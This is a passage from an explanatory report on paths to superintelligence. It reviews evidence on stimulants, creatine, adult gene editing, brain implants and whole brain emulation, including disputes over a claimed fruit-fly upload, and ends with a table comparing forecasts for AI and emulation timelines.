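The gains concern memory and attention. Roberts and colleagues did not pool tests of reasoning as a category, and a drug that helps someone stay alert may not help them see why a proof fails. Even the better results may not carry over to ordinary study. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (2025) found no gain in exam scores, although surveys suggest that 4 to 8% of students use such stimulants. A 2010 meta-analysis concluded that people taking modafinil or methylphenidate may overestimate how well they are performing.

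Modafinil helps tired people more than rested ones. Bostrom and Sandberg cite trials in which it improved attention and working memory in sleep-deprived doctors and pilots, though naps did better than the drug when people had to stay awake for 48 hours. The drug could be very useful to a research team working through the night, but it mostly returns people to their rested level.

### Creatine

For a while, creatine looked like a cheap way to make adults much more intelligent. Muscle and brain cells use it to regenerate their energy supply, and athletes have taken it for decades. In 2003 Caroline Rae and her colleagues gave it to 45 young vegetarians and found very large improvements in reasoning and working memory. A conservative estimate put each improvement at the equivalent of about 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation.

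*The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance* (Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trial with 123 people. Each participant took 5 grams of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six, in random order, without knowing which was which. On Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete patterns of shapes, participants on creatine solved on average 0.23 more puzzles out of 20. On a working-memory test of repeating digits backwards, they got 0.41 more sequences right. If these had been IQ tests, the gains would have been about 1 and 2.5 points.

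Neither result was statistically significant. The reasoning result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 3 or 4. Sandkühler and colleagues also compared how well different hypotheses predicted the data, and found weak to moderate support for a small benefit and strong evidence against one as large as Rae's. Eight exploratory tests, covering skills such as attention and verbal fluency, showed no sign of improvement. Vegetarians, who get almost no creatine from food, gained no more than meat-eaters. Side effects, most often digestive problems, affected 17% of people on creatine and 4% on placebo.

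Pooling more trials gives somewhat more positive results. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 trials with 492 participants, including some patients. According to *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, a 2026 review, the pooled effect on memory was 0.31 standard deviations, and people also completed tests of attention and processing speed faster, but overall cognitive function did not improve significantly. The benefits were clearer in people with existing health conditions, according to the review, so 0.31 may overstate the gain a healthy scientist could expect.

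The brain makes its own creatine and may take up little from outside, so the doses may have been too low. In *Dose–Response of Creatine Supplementation on Cognitive Function in Healthy Young Adults*, a 2023 trial, people who took 10 or 20 grams a day for six weeks did no better than those on placebo. But with about ten people in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Machado (2026), in *Creatine and cognitive function*, attributes the inconsistent results partly to limited uptake and partly to weaknesses in how researchers ran the trials. Like modafinil, creatine may help most after sleep loss. Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance*, report that a single dose reduced the decline in performance among 29 people kept awake for 21 hours.

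### Why large gains from simple changes are unlikely

There is an evolutionary reason to expect small effects. If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without drawbacks, and intelligence helped our ancestors have surviving children, the change would probably have evolved already. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) calls this "Algernon's law". A drug that raises the level of one brain chemical makes the kind of change that mutations could easily have produced.

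The argument has exceptions. A change may have taken too much energy when food was scarce but not now, or it may need materials that were never available to evolution, such as metal wires. People may also be willing to accept drawbacks that natural selection would remove. Creatine might fit the first exception, since it helps supply energy. But the argument is still a reason to expect that a pill with a large effect would have a drawback.

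Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of research on amplifying intelligence, wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, or about one in a trillion. He dismisses drugs, brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce" by that standard. Someone who only wanted a laboratory to work a little faster could reasonably disagree, but would still need to show that the method worked. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* points out that a key difficulty is having a good reason to think a method raises general intelligence. Because scores vary a lot between sittings, confirming a gain of 2 points takes hundreds of participants and a broad set of tests.

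Electrical stimulation has the same difficulty. The most common form passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp to make the neurons underneath more or less likely to fire. In 2015 Jared Horvath and his colleagues pooled trials of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any of the cognitive outcomes they could analyse. Repeated sessions may do better. In 2022 a Boston University group reported that 20 minutes of alternating current a day for four consecutive days improved recall of word lists in people over 65, and that the improvement lasted at least a month. However, these people's memory had room to recover, and the test was narrow. Benson-Tilsen guesses that magnetic stimulation, which uses pulses from a coil held against the head, might remove something that is holding a person back but would probably not raise their best thinking.

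### Editing genes in the adult brain

The most ambitious proposal for adults is *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and kman, 2023), an essay by two pseudonymous writers on the discussion site LessWrong. They propose changing hundreds or thousands of genetic variants related to intelligence in the neurons of a living person. They had been interested in embryo selection, but recent progress in AI persuaded them that there might not be time for it. They hoped to make the people working on AI safety more intelligent.

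Their plan relies on newer relatives of CRISPR. The original tool cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell often repairs the break badly. A base editor chemically changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands, and a prime editor copies a short new sequence into the DNA from a template. According to the essay, base editors cause 92% fewer off-target edits than the original tool. As with a COVID-19 vaccine, doctors would inject tiny bubbles of fat containing messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Brain cells that absorbed the bubbles would then make the editor.

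GeneSmith and kman estimate the gain by starting from perfect edits in an embryo and multiplying by a series of rough discounts:

0.50 (edits that succeed in each cell) × 0.50 (effect remaining in an adult) × 0.90 (variants the tools can reach) × 0.98 (variants outside protein-coding DNA, which are safer to edit) × 0.95 (after harm from stray edits) ≈ 0.21

With the genetic data available in 2023, they thought perfect embryo editing would add at most about 30 IQ points, which implies about 6 for an adult. They reach their much larger figure of over 100 points by assuming 2,500 edits and a genetic study of 3 million people who had taken intelligence tests. The most they could find made in a single human cell was 31 different edits, in a cell type that is unusually easy to edit. They suggest making about 100 edits per treatment, so 2,500 would take about 25 treatments.

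Delivery is the first obstacle. Most fat bubbles injected into the blood end up in the liver. The rest have to cross the blood–brain barrier, the tightly sealed vessel walls that keep most substances out of the brain, and then enter neurons in every region. The essay suggests coating the bubbles with a peptide that an existing receptor carries across the barrier, as researchers have done to deliver chemotherapy to other brain cells. Viruses enter cells more easily, but one dose primes the immune system to destroy later ones, which is a serious problem because the plan needs 25 doses.

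In the comments on *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing*, the manager of a laboratory that modifies immune cells wrote that even in a dish it is hard to get new genetic material into more than 70% of the cells. The manager thought it would take 10 to 20 years just to prove the concept in mice. GeneSmith replied that companies treating brain diseases had strong reasons to solve delivery anyway, and that one already had a virus that reached 5 to 20% of brain cells in animals. In a separate study, researchers made a single edit in about 60% of the neurons in a mouse's brain. These results are encouraging for diseases with one genetic cause, but neither comes close to hundreds of edits per cell.

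Even with better delivery, the edits might do nothing in an adult. The studies that link variants to intelligence compare people who have had different variants since conception. A variant may act by guiding how the brain grows, in which case changing it at 40 would be too late. The essay gives the example of DCX, a gene involved in the migration of young neurons, whose activity falls about eightyfold between the second trimester of pregnancy and the age of 27. But GeneSmith and kman point out that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and that groups of genes involved in synapses (the connections between neurons) stay active throughout adult life. They also cite adults whom gene therapy has cured of sickle cell disease, but this is a weak comparison because the body constantly makes new blood cells and rarely replaces neurons.

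The figure of 0.50 they use for the effect remaining in an adult is therefore a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. One sceptical commenter thought perhaps 1 to 20% of the influence on adult cognition lies outside brain development. Using those values instead of 50% reduces the gain of 100 points to between 2 and 40, and the gain of 6 points to at most 2.5. Benson-Tilsen's estimate is higher, with an "optimistic ceiling" of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

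Other commenters worried about changes to personality and about overshooting. If thousands of variants all slightly shift the same few quantities, such as how readily synapses change, then flipping them all could push those quantities far past their best values.

Experiments in adult animals could answer some of these questions fairly cheaply. GeneSmith later reported founding a company, opening a laboratory and starting work on cultured cells, but this is still far from producing an edited mouse that learns faster. Their later essay *How to Make Superbabies* is about embryos. Benson-Tilsen also prefers to work on embryos, and accepts that this cannot benefit anyone now alive in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see*.

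### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain implants have improved quickly, but the gains have been in restoring lost functions. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used its 1,024 electrodes to control a computer cursor by intending to move. The company reported that he reached 8 bits per second, with one bit being the information in a yes-or-no choice. Its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. By early 2026 Neuralink counted 21 people in its trials. Other groups have decoded attempted speech. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reached 62 words a minute with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, compared with about 160 in normal conversation.

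For Arbaugh, 8 bits per second restores a large part of daily life. Someone with working hands would need brain surgery to control a cursor slightly less well than they already can with a mouse. The implant also would not improve their decisions about where to move the cursor.

Later work gives some support to Bostrom's view that the brain's processing is the bottleneck. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people's actions, such as typing, playing video games or solving puzzles, convey only about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. If the brain reduces a billion bits to ten, sending it more data will not help much. However, the estimate concerns input and output, and far more information moves between regions inside the brain.

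Benson-Tilsen would therefore put the extra wiring inside the brain. Long-range nerve fibres and their insulation take up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant regions matters a lot for intelligence. Metal wires or optical fibres carry signals faster than nerves and take up less space, so using them to connect electrodes in several regions could add long-distance connections. He prefers this to linking the brain with a computer because neurons already adapt to each other, whereas nobody knows how to write software whose output would be useful to them. He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections. Existing implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many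 connections, but it is unclear how much better two linked people would think than two people talking.

Those who expect a closer coupling with AI answer Bostrom differently, arguing that the brain's own limits matter less if an AI does the extra processing. Musk has long argued this, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts that people will eventually merge with AI. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced in January 2026 that its long-term aim is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. To avoid putting hardware into brain tissue, it plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and carry the signals with methods such as ultrasound. Much of the technology for this research programme does not yet exist.

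The reply works only if the link adds something to what the same AI can already do for a person at a keyboard. An implant might save time, or pick up half-formed ideas the person could not put into words. But the AI would have to interpret the thoughts it read, and the person would still have to understand the answer at the brain's usual speed. A person who acted on the answer without understanding it would only be following the AI's advice. A fair test would compare people using an AI through an implant with equally able people using it through a screen, but trials so far have given implants only to people with serious medical conditions.

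More capable AI would make linking a brain to it more valuable, but may make the other methods of enhancing adults less valuable. In the discussion of the gene-editing proposal, one commenter argued that IQ is losing value every year as language models take over more of the clever work, and that knowing what to ask for will matter more. Another replied that using these models well is itself an intellectual skill. If AI research stalled, people would gain much less from connecting their brains to AI, while gene-editing researchers would have the decades they need.

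## What does it take to emulate a human brain, and how far has the work come?

Drugs, gene editing and implants try to improve a living brain, while whole brain emulation would copy one into a computer. Nobody has emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. Maps of brain wiring have become much cheaper, and researchers may soon be able to afford one of a whole mouse brain. They are much further from recording every neuron in a large brain, or from knowing the rules by which its connections change as it learns.

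An emulation has to reproduce what causes the original brain's behaviour, whereas a system that only matches the behaviour is a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a simulation might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

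The distinction comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, written when emulation was largely a theoretical idea. Its stages were scanning, interpreting the images and running the model. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work a little differently, into recording the activity of living brains, mapping the wiring of dead ones, and building computer models from both kinds of data. They give recording a larger place because wiring alone does not reveal what each neuron does. They judge that all three capabilities have advanced substantially since 2008, though unevenly across species:

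| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten worms | about half the neurons | 136 neurons, crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | about 80% of the brain, slowly | circuits for eye movement and swimming |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | most of the brain, without separating every neuron | whole brain of simplified neurons, feeding and grooming |
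| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%), partly corrected | up to 1 million neurons (about 1%) | about 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%), mostly uncorrected | tiny patches, in clinical settings | whole brain of simplified neurons, with guessed wiring |

### Recording neurons at work

Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Researchers can detect spikes with electrodes. They can also give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike, and film the glow through a microscope. Electrodes are fast but reach few cells. Calcium imaging covers many more, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, so spikes that come close together blur into one.

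In 2008 researchers could record a few hundred neurons at once with electrodes and a few thousand with calcium imaging. They can now record several thousand with electrodes and about a million with calcium imaging in the mouse cortex. A newer method, which films voltage changes directly, has gone from hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands. Taking into account recording speed as well as the number of neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings carry about a hundred times more information than they did in 2008.

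According to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best optical recordings sample a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human, which is about 860,000 times what researchers can manage today.

Larger microscopes alone would not close this gap. Brain tissue scatters light, so researchers can pick out individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect complete recordings of mammalian brains in the foreseeable future. Small animals are also hard to record. The best recordings of the worm capture about half its neurons when it is held still. When it can crawl, they capture less than a third, because its body bends into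 shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

The proposed solution is to study small animals until researchers can predict a neuron's activity from its wiring and molecules, then apply what they learn to larger brains. This requires data on both activity and structure from the same animal. Teams at Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google Research have recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva as it responded to a series of tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that this took hundreds of attempts. Tracing the neurons was still under way when he wrote.

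In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues activated the worm's head neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often spread in ways that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. Worms rely unusually heavily on this kind of signalling, so wiring may be a better guide in mammals, but nobody has measured a mammalian brain thoroughly enough to know.

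### What it costs to map a mouse brain

A connectome is a map of every neuron and connection in a brain. To make one, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to check its work. This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

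According to Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole mapping project could take 17 years. Schons remembers finding the idea of brain emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost about $100 million, and he attributes the change to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated tracing.

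**Expansion microscopy** enlarges brain tissue before it is imaged. Technicians fill the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which makes it swell to as much as 20 times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes cannot distinguish details less than about 200 nanometres apart, but after a 16-fold expansion they can resolve details of about 20 nanometres in the original tissue, which is enough to trace neurons. Technicians can also stain chosen proteins in the expanded tissue, which helps to show each neuron's type and the chemical signals it responds to. Electron microscopes produce grey images that reveal little of this.

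**Protein barcodes** make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into a mouse's brain. Different neurons make different combinations of the proteins, which show up as different colours after staining. If tracing software loses a neuron at a damaged spot, it can look for the same combination on the other side, even hundreds of micrometres away. In a test on mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But the neurons have to make the proteins while the animal is alive, so the method could not help with an already preserved human brain.

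**Automated tracing** has also improved on its own. Google Research trained a system called PATHFINDER on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It learned how real neurons branch and curve, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons says it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million. PATHFINDER therefore removes most of the cost, but the total would reach $100 million only if imaging also became much cheaper and barcodes or better software did more of the checking. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, even if software does almost all the proofreading. That figure seems safer. The barcode test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times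 larger. The largest projects under way in 2025 aimed to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, roughly 2,400 times that of a mouse. The work needed to image it is easiest to compare in microscope-years, meaning the number of microscopes multiplied by the years they run:

microscope-years = volume of the brain ÷ volume one microscope images in a year

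Wellcome's plan for the mouse called for 20 × 5 = 100 microscope-years to image about 500 cubic millimetres, so each microscope would cover 5 cubic millimetres a year. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments with expansion microscopy. One group imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at a resolution good enough for tracing. A microscope running nonstop at that rate would cover 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. Another group built a microscope that collects data about 56 times faster, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron.

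| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, as planned for the mouse | 5 | 240,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 1.35 | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at the faster microscope's speed | 75 | 16,000 |

The last row describes an instrument nobody has built. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 1,600 of them. At the faster microscope's present price of $175,000 to $250,000, they would cost $280 million to $400 million if each one lasted the full ten years. Staining for more proteins than one pass can show would require more passes, and three passes would take 48,000 microscope-years. The images from a single pass would fill 1 to 3 zettabytes, or 1 to 3 billion terabytes.

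Imaging is only part of the cost. Schons multiplies his estimate for the mouse by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome. At $100 per neuron, roughly what recent projects on small animals have paid, it would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron.

Better AI helps most with tracing and proofreading, which are computing problems. It helps much less with the chemistry, slicing and imaging, whose speed depends on the materials and instruments. For this reason, Schons doubts that rapid progress in AI would speed up the whole process as much as it would speed up tracing and proofreading. If AI research stalled, existing tracing tools would still work, and the physical steps would take as long as before.

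### Turning a map into a working model

The simplest models treat a neuron as a leaky container of electrical charge. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which drifts back towards a resting level between signals:

change in voltage per millisecond = (resting voltage − voltage + input) ÷ *τ*

Here *τ* is the time in milliseconds that the voltage takes to fade most of the way back to rest. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the model neuron fires, sends a signal to every neuron it connects to, and resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the flow of charged particles through its membrane. These models require many more measured values per neuron, few of which researchers have obtained.

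A shortage of measurements holds the field back more than a shortage of computing power. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and the volunteer project OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011, but no model yet reproduces most of what a worm does. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body and crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its makers could check only five of the neuron models against direct electrical recordings.

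Other researchers have ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings. The best predictions stay accurate for at most 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, compared with the 284 used so far.

The most successful model built on a complete wiring map, or connectome, is of the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the fly's connectome into a network of about 140,000 leaky neurons and 50 million connections. They set the strength of each connection by counting the synapses between the two neurons, and used software to infer from images of the brain whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the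 neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Stimulating touch neurons in the antennae activated the grooming circuit. Much of this matched experiments on real flies, even though the model treats all neurons as nearly identical. However, most of the model's neurons stayed silent, and it cannot learn.

Models of the mouse brain still cover only small regions. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, cited as an example a model of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. About 52,000 are modelled in detail, and the rest are simpler neurons placed around them. The modellers had to infer the wiring from statistics because no complete map of the region existed.

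In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the largest but least faithful model, simulating 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI). It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The processors spent much of that time waiting for signals from one another. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which shows bundles of nerve fibres but no individual neurons. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The simulation is good evidence that computers can handle a network of this size, but it gives almost no evidence of whether anyone could fill in the right connections.

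### The fly "upload" of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, next to a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim. The company's later explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious.

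Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. (Shiu worked on the project and owns shares in the company. He is also an author of the 2025 report.) The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The activity spreads through the model's connections.
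3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and translates their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left".
4. The body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

Separate software, trained to imitate a fly's gait, moves the legs. In a real fly, neurons in the nerve cord do this, but Eon's model leaves them out. Eon acknowledges that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and describes the visual activity in the display as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

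Scientists objected to the word "uploaded" more than to the engineering. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon had not explained its claim of 91% accurate behaviour, and pointed out that the fly does not fly. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the model lacked the chemical signals and connection strengths of a real brain. The model does contain rough estimates of both, but they come from images, not from measurements of living neurons. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who advises Eon, said he had urged the company not to declare a fly uploaded without very good evidence.

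The most damaging objection is that the video would look much the same without the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could tell the body to groom when dusty, eat when it touches sugar and otherwise walk. A more lifelike virtual fly already exists, and it uses no connectome. Researchers at Janelia trained an artificial network to copy the movements of real flies, and Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how the virtual fly walks and flies along complicated paths. Eon's brain model may be doing something realistic inside, but the fly's behaviour in the video doesn't test that.

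Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees and that Eon had reached an early one. By that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, as was every earlier model that used some real wiring. One commenter on the essay made a better case for Eon's approach. Artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete or round off many of their connections, so brains may also tolerate a good deal of error, and it makes sense to build rough models and see where they fail. Another replied that networks tolerate small independent errors because these average out. Errors that affect every neuron in the same way, such as leaving out a chemical signal, are more dangerous, as the effects of a tiny dose of LSD suggest.

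### How synapses change

The strength of a synapse changes with use, and these changes are thought to store most of what a person learns. Eon's fly, BAAIWorm and Shiu's model all keep their learned connections fixed. A human emulation built this way might answer a question using what the original person knew, but it would form no lasting memory of the exchange.

An emulation with fixed synapses would be partly comparable to the patient Henry Molaison. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation and recall his childhood, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. Unlike such an emulation, he could learn some new skills with practice, because synapses elsewhere in his brain still changed.

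To make an emulation learn, programmers need to know how much each synapse changes and when. Experiments have revealed parts of the answer. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo reported that in rat neurons grown in a dish, a synapse became stronger if the sending neuron repeatedly fired just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fired just after. A common formula for the strengthening is:

change in strength = *A* × e^(−*Δt*/*τ*)

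*A* is the largest possible change, *Δt* is the gap between the two spikes in milliseconds, and *τ* is about 20 milliseconds. This *τ* is a different constant from the one in the voltage equation. With *τ* at 20 milliseconds, spikes 5 milliseconds apart strengthen the synapse nearly six times as much as spikes 40 milliseconds apart.

The formula describes one kind of change, in one kind of cell, under artificial conditions. Some synapses weaken for a fraction of a second after heavy use and then recover. Longer-lasting changes develop over minutes or hours and may require the cell to make new proteins. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Sleep, stress, hormones, drugs and genes affect these changes, but a formula based on spike timing does not include them.

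A scan of a dead brain cannot supply the missing rules. It records the state of each synapse at one moment, including its size, which gives some idea of its strength. But many different histories and rules could have produced the same state. Scanning the brain again after it has learned something is impossible because the first scan destroys it. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one is also difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex, which could easily hide the effects of training.

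Researchers can watch some synapses change in living animals, but only a small sample near the brain's surface. They could also stimulate neurons in dishes under many conditions and then examine their molecules, or try to calculate the rules by simulating those molecules in detail. Nobody knows how many experiments would be enough. People probably share most of the rules, since they share most of their molecular machinery, so researchers might need to work out the rules only once and adjust them for individual genes, though every person's wiring would need a new scan.

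Mistakes in these rules may take a long time to show up. A model that strengthens its synapses slightly too much could behave normally for an hour and become unstable after a month. A five-minute test, the length of the Fudan simulation, would not catch this.

### A generic brain or a particular person

There is no agreed test for a successful emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a later web edition of the report, requires at minimum that a model include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, represent different types of cell and run on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets these requirements is a candidate emulation, however accurate or inaccurate it is. The minimum does not include learning, but Schons, writing alone, argues that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by activity.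 The lower standard may be enough for a scientist studying how a fly detects sugar, but an emulated person expected to hold down a job would have to meet the higher one.

An emulation's accuracy then has to be judged by its neural activity as well as its behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), from a non-profit group that promotes emulation research, argues that the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns and rhythms as those of the living animal, including when it is idle. Matching recordings of this activity would not prove that the model is accurate, because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. A stronger test is to silence or stimulate chosen neurons in the animal and the model, and check that both respond in the same way. Researchers can do this in flies and worms. In people they could do it only in small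 areas of the brain, during surgery or other treatment, so confidence in a human emulation would depend largely on success with the same methods in animals.

A model that passed all these tests might still not be a copy of any particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals to get enough. Pooling works well for features that people share, such as how a certain type of neuron responds to a signal, but not for memories. Memories depend on details that differ from one brain to the next, so averaging the synapses of ten people would not produce a typical memory.

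A generic model of a human brain is much easier to build than an upload of a particular person. If a slice of tissue is damaged, the builders of a generic model can fill the gap with data from someone else's brain, but for an upload the loss may be permanent. They can also test a generic model against any healthy person. The obvious way to test an upload is to ask it about things that only the original person knew. Because the scan would destroy that person's brain, the answers would have to be recorded beforehand. Friends would be poor judges, since a language model trained on the person's letters might convince them too. Measuring neurons could not settle the separate question of whether a perfect copy would be the same person.

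The lower bar may be too low for an emulation meant to lead to superintelligence. Bostrom's sped-up engineer, for example, has to know engineering, which a generic brain would never have studied. Its builders would have to either copy a trained engineer's memories or get the learning rules right and then teach the emulation engineering.

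## Which route is likely to arrive first?

AI is likely to reach superintelligence first. In the fastest serious forecasts, it gets there about twenty years or more before emulation and genetic enhancement, and in the slowest, at roughly the same time. Another route could still come first if AI progress stalled, if governments halted it for decades, or if someone found a treatment that made adults much more intelligent.

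### The forecasts side by side

Forecasters define their milestones differently, so the dates mean little without the definitions. An early forecast for AI comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. A later forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives an expert median of 2050. Metaculus's forecast falls between the two. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked researchers which approaches might lead to human-level AI and when they expected it.

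Schons gives dates for emulating a series of animals. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), a team led by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston asked 312 neuroscientists similar questions. Anders Sandberg made an estimate in 2014 with a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the computing power an emulation needs, and calculates an arrival date. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates.

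The last two rows of the table add the length of a pregnancy and 25 years to the date when a laboratory might choose the embryos, rather than giving anyone's forecast.

| Source | Milestone | Date | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers without AI | probably 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
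| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | the same |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes several set tests | August 2028 | none |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | none |
| Müller and Bostrom, surveyed 2012–13 | Machine that does most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | science continues without major disruption |
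| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | it arrives before 2100 |
| Schons, 2026 | Accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | better data, about $100 million |
| Schons, 2026 | Convincing emulation of a mouse | 2030s | the small brain worked, about $1 billion |
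| Schons, 2026 | Emulation of a generic human brain | late 2040s | the small brain worked, tens of billions of dollars |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation | around 2060 | his guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Human emulation | around 2125 | none |
| Embryo selected in December 2026 | The child turns 25 | 2052 | selection works |
| Iterated selection starting in 2033 | The children turn 25 | 2064 | ten six-month cycles, all successful |

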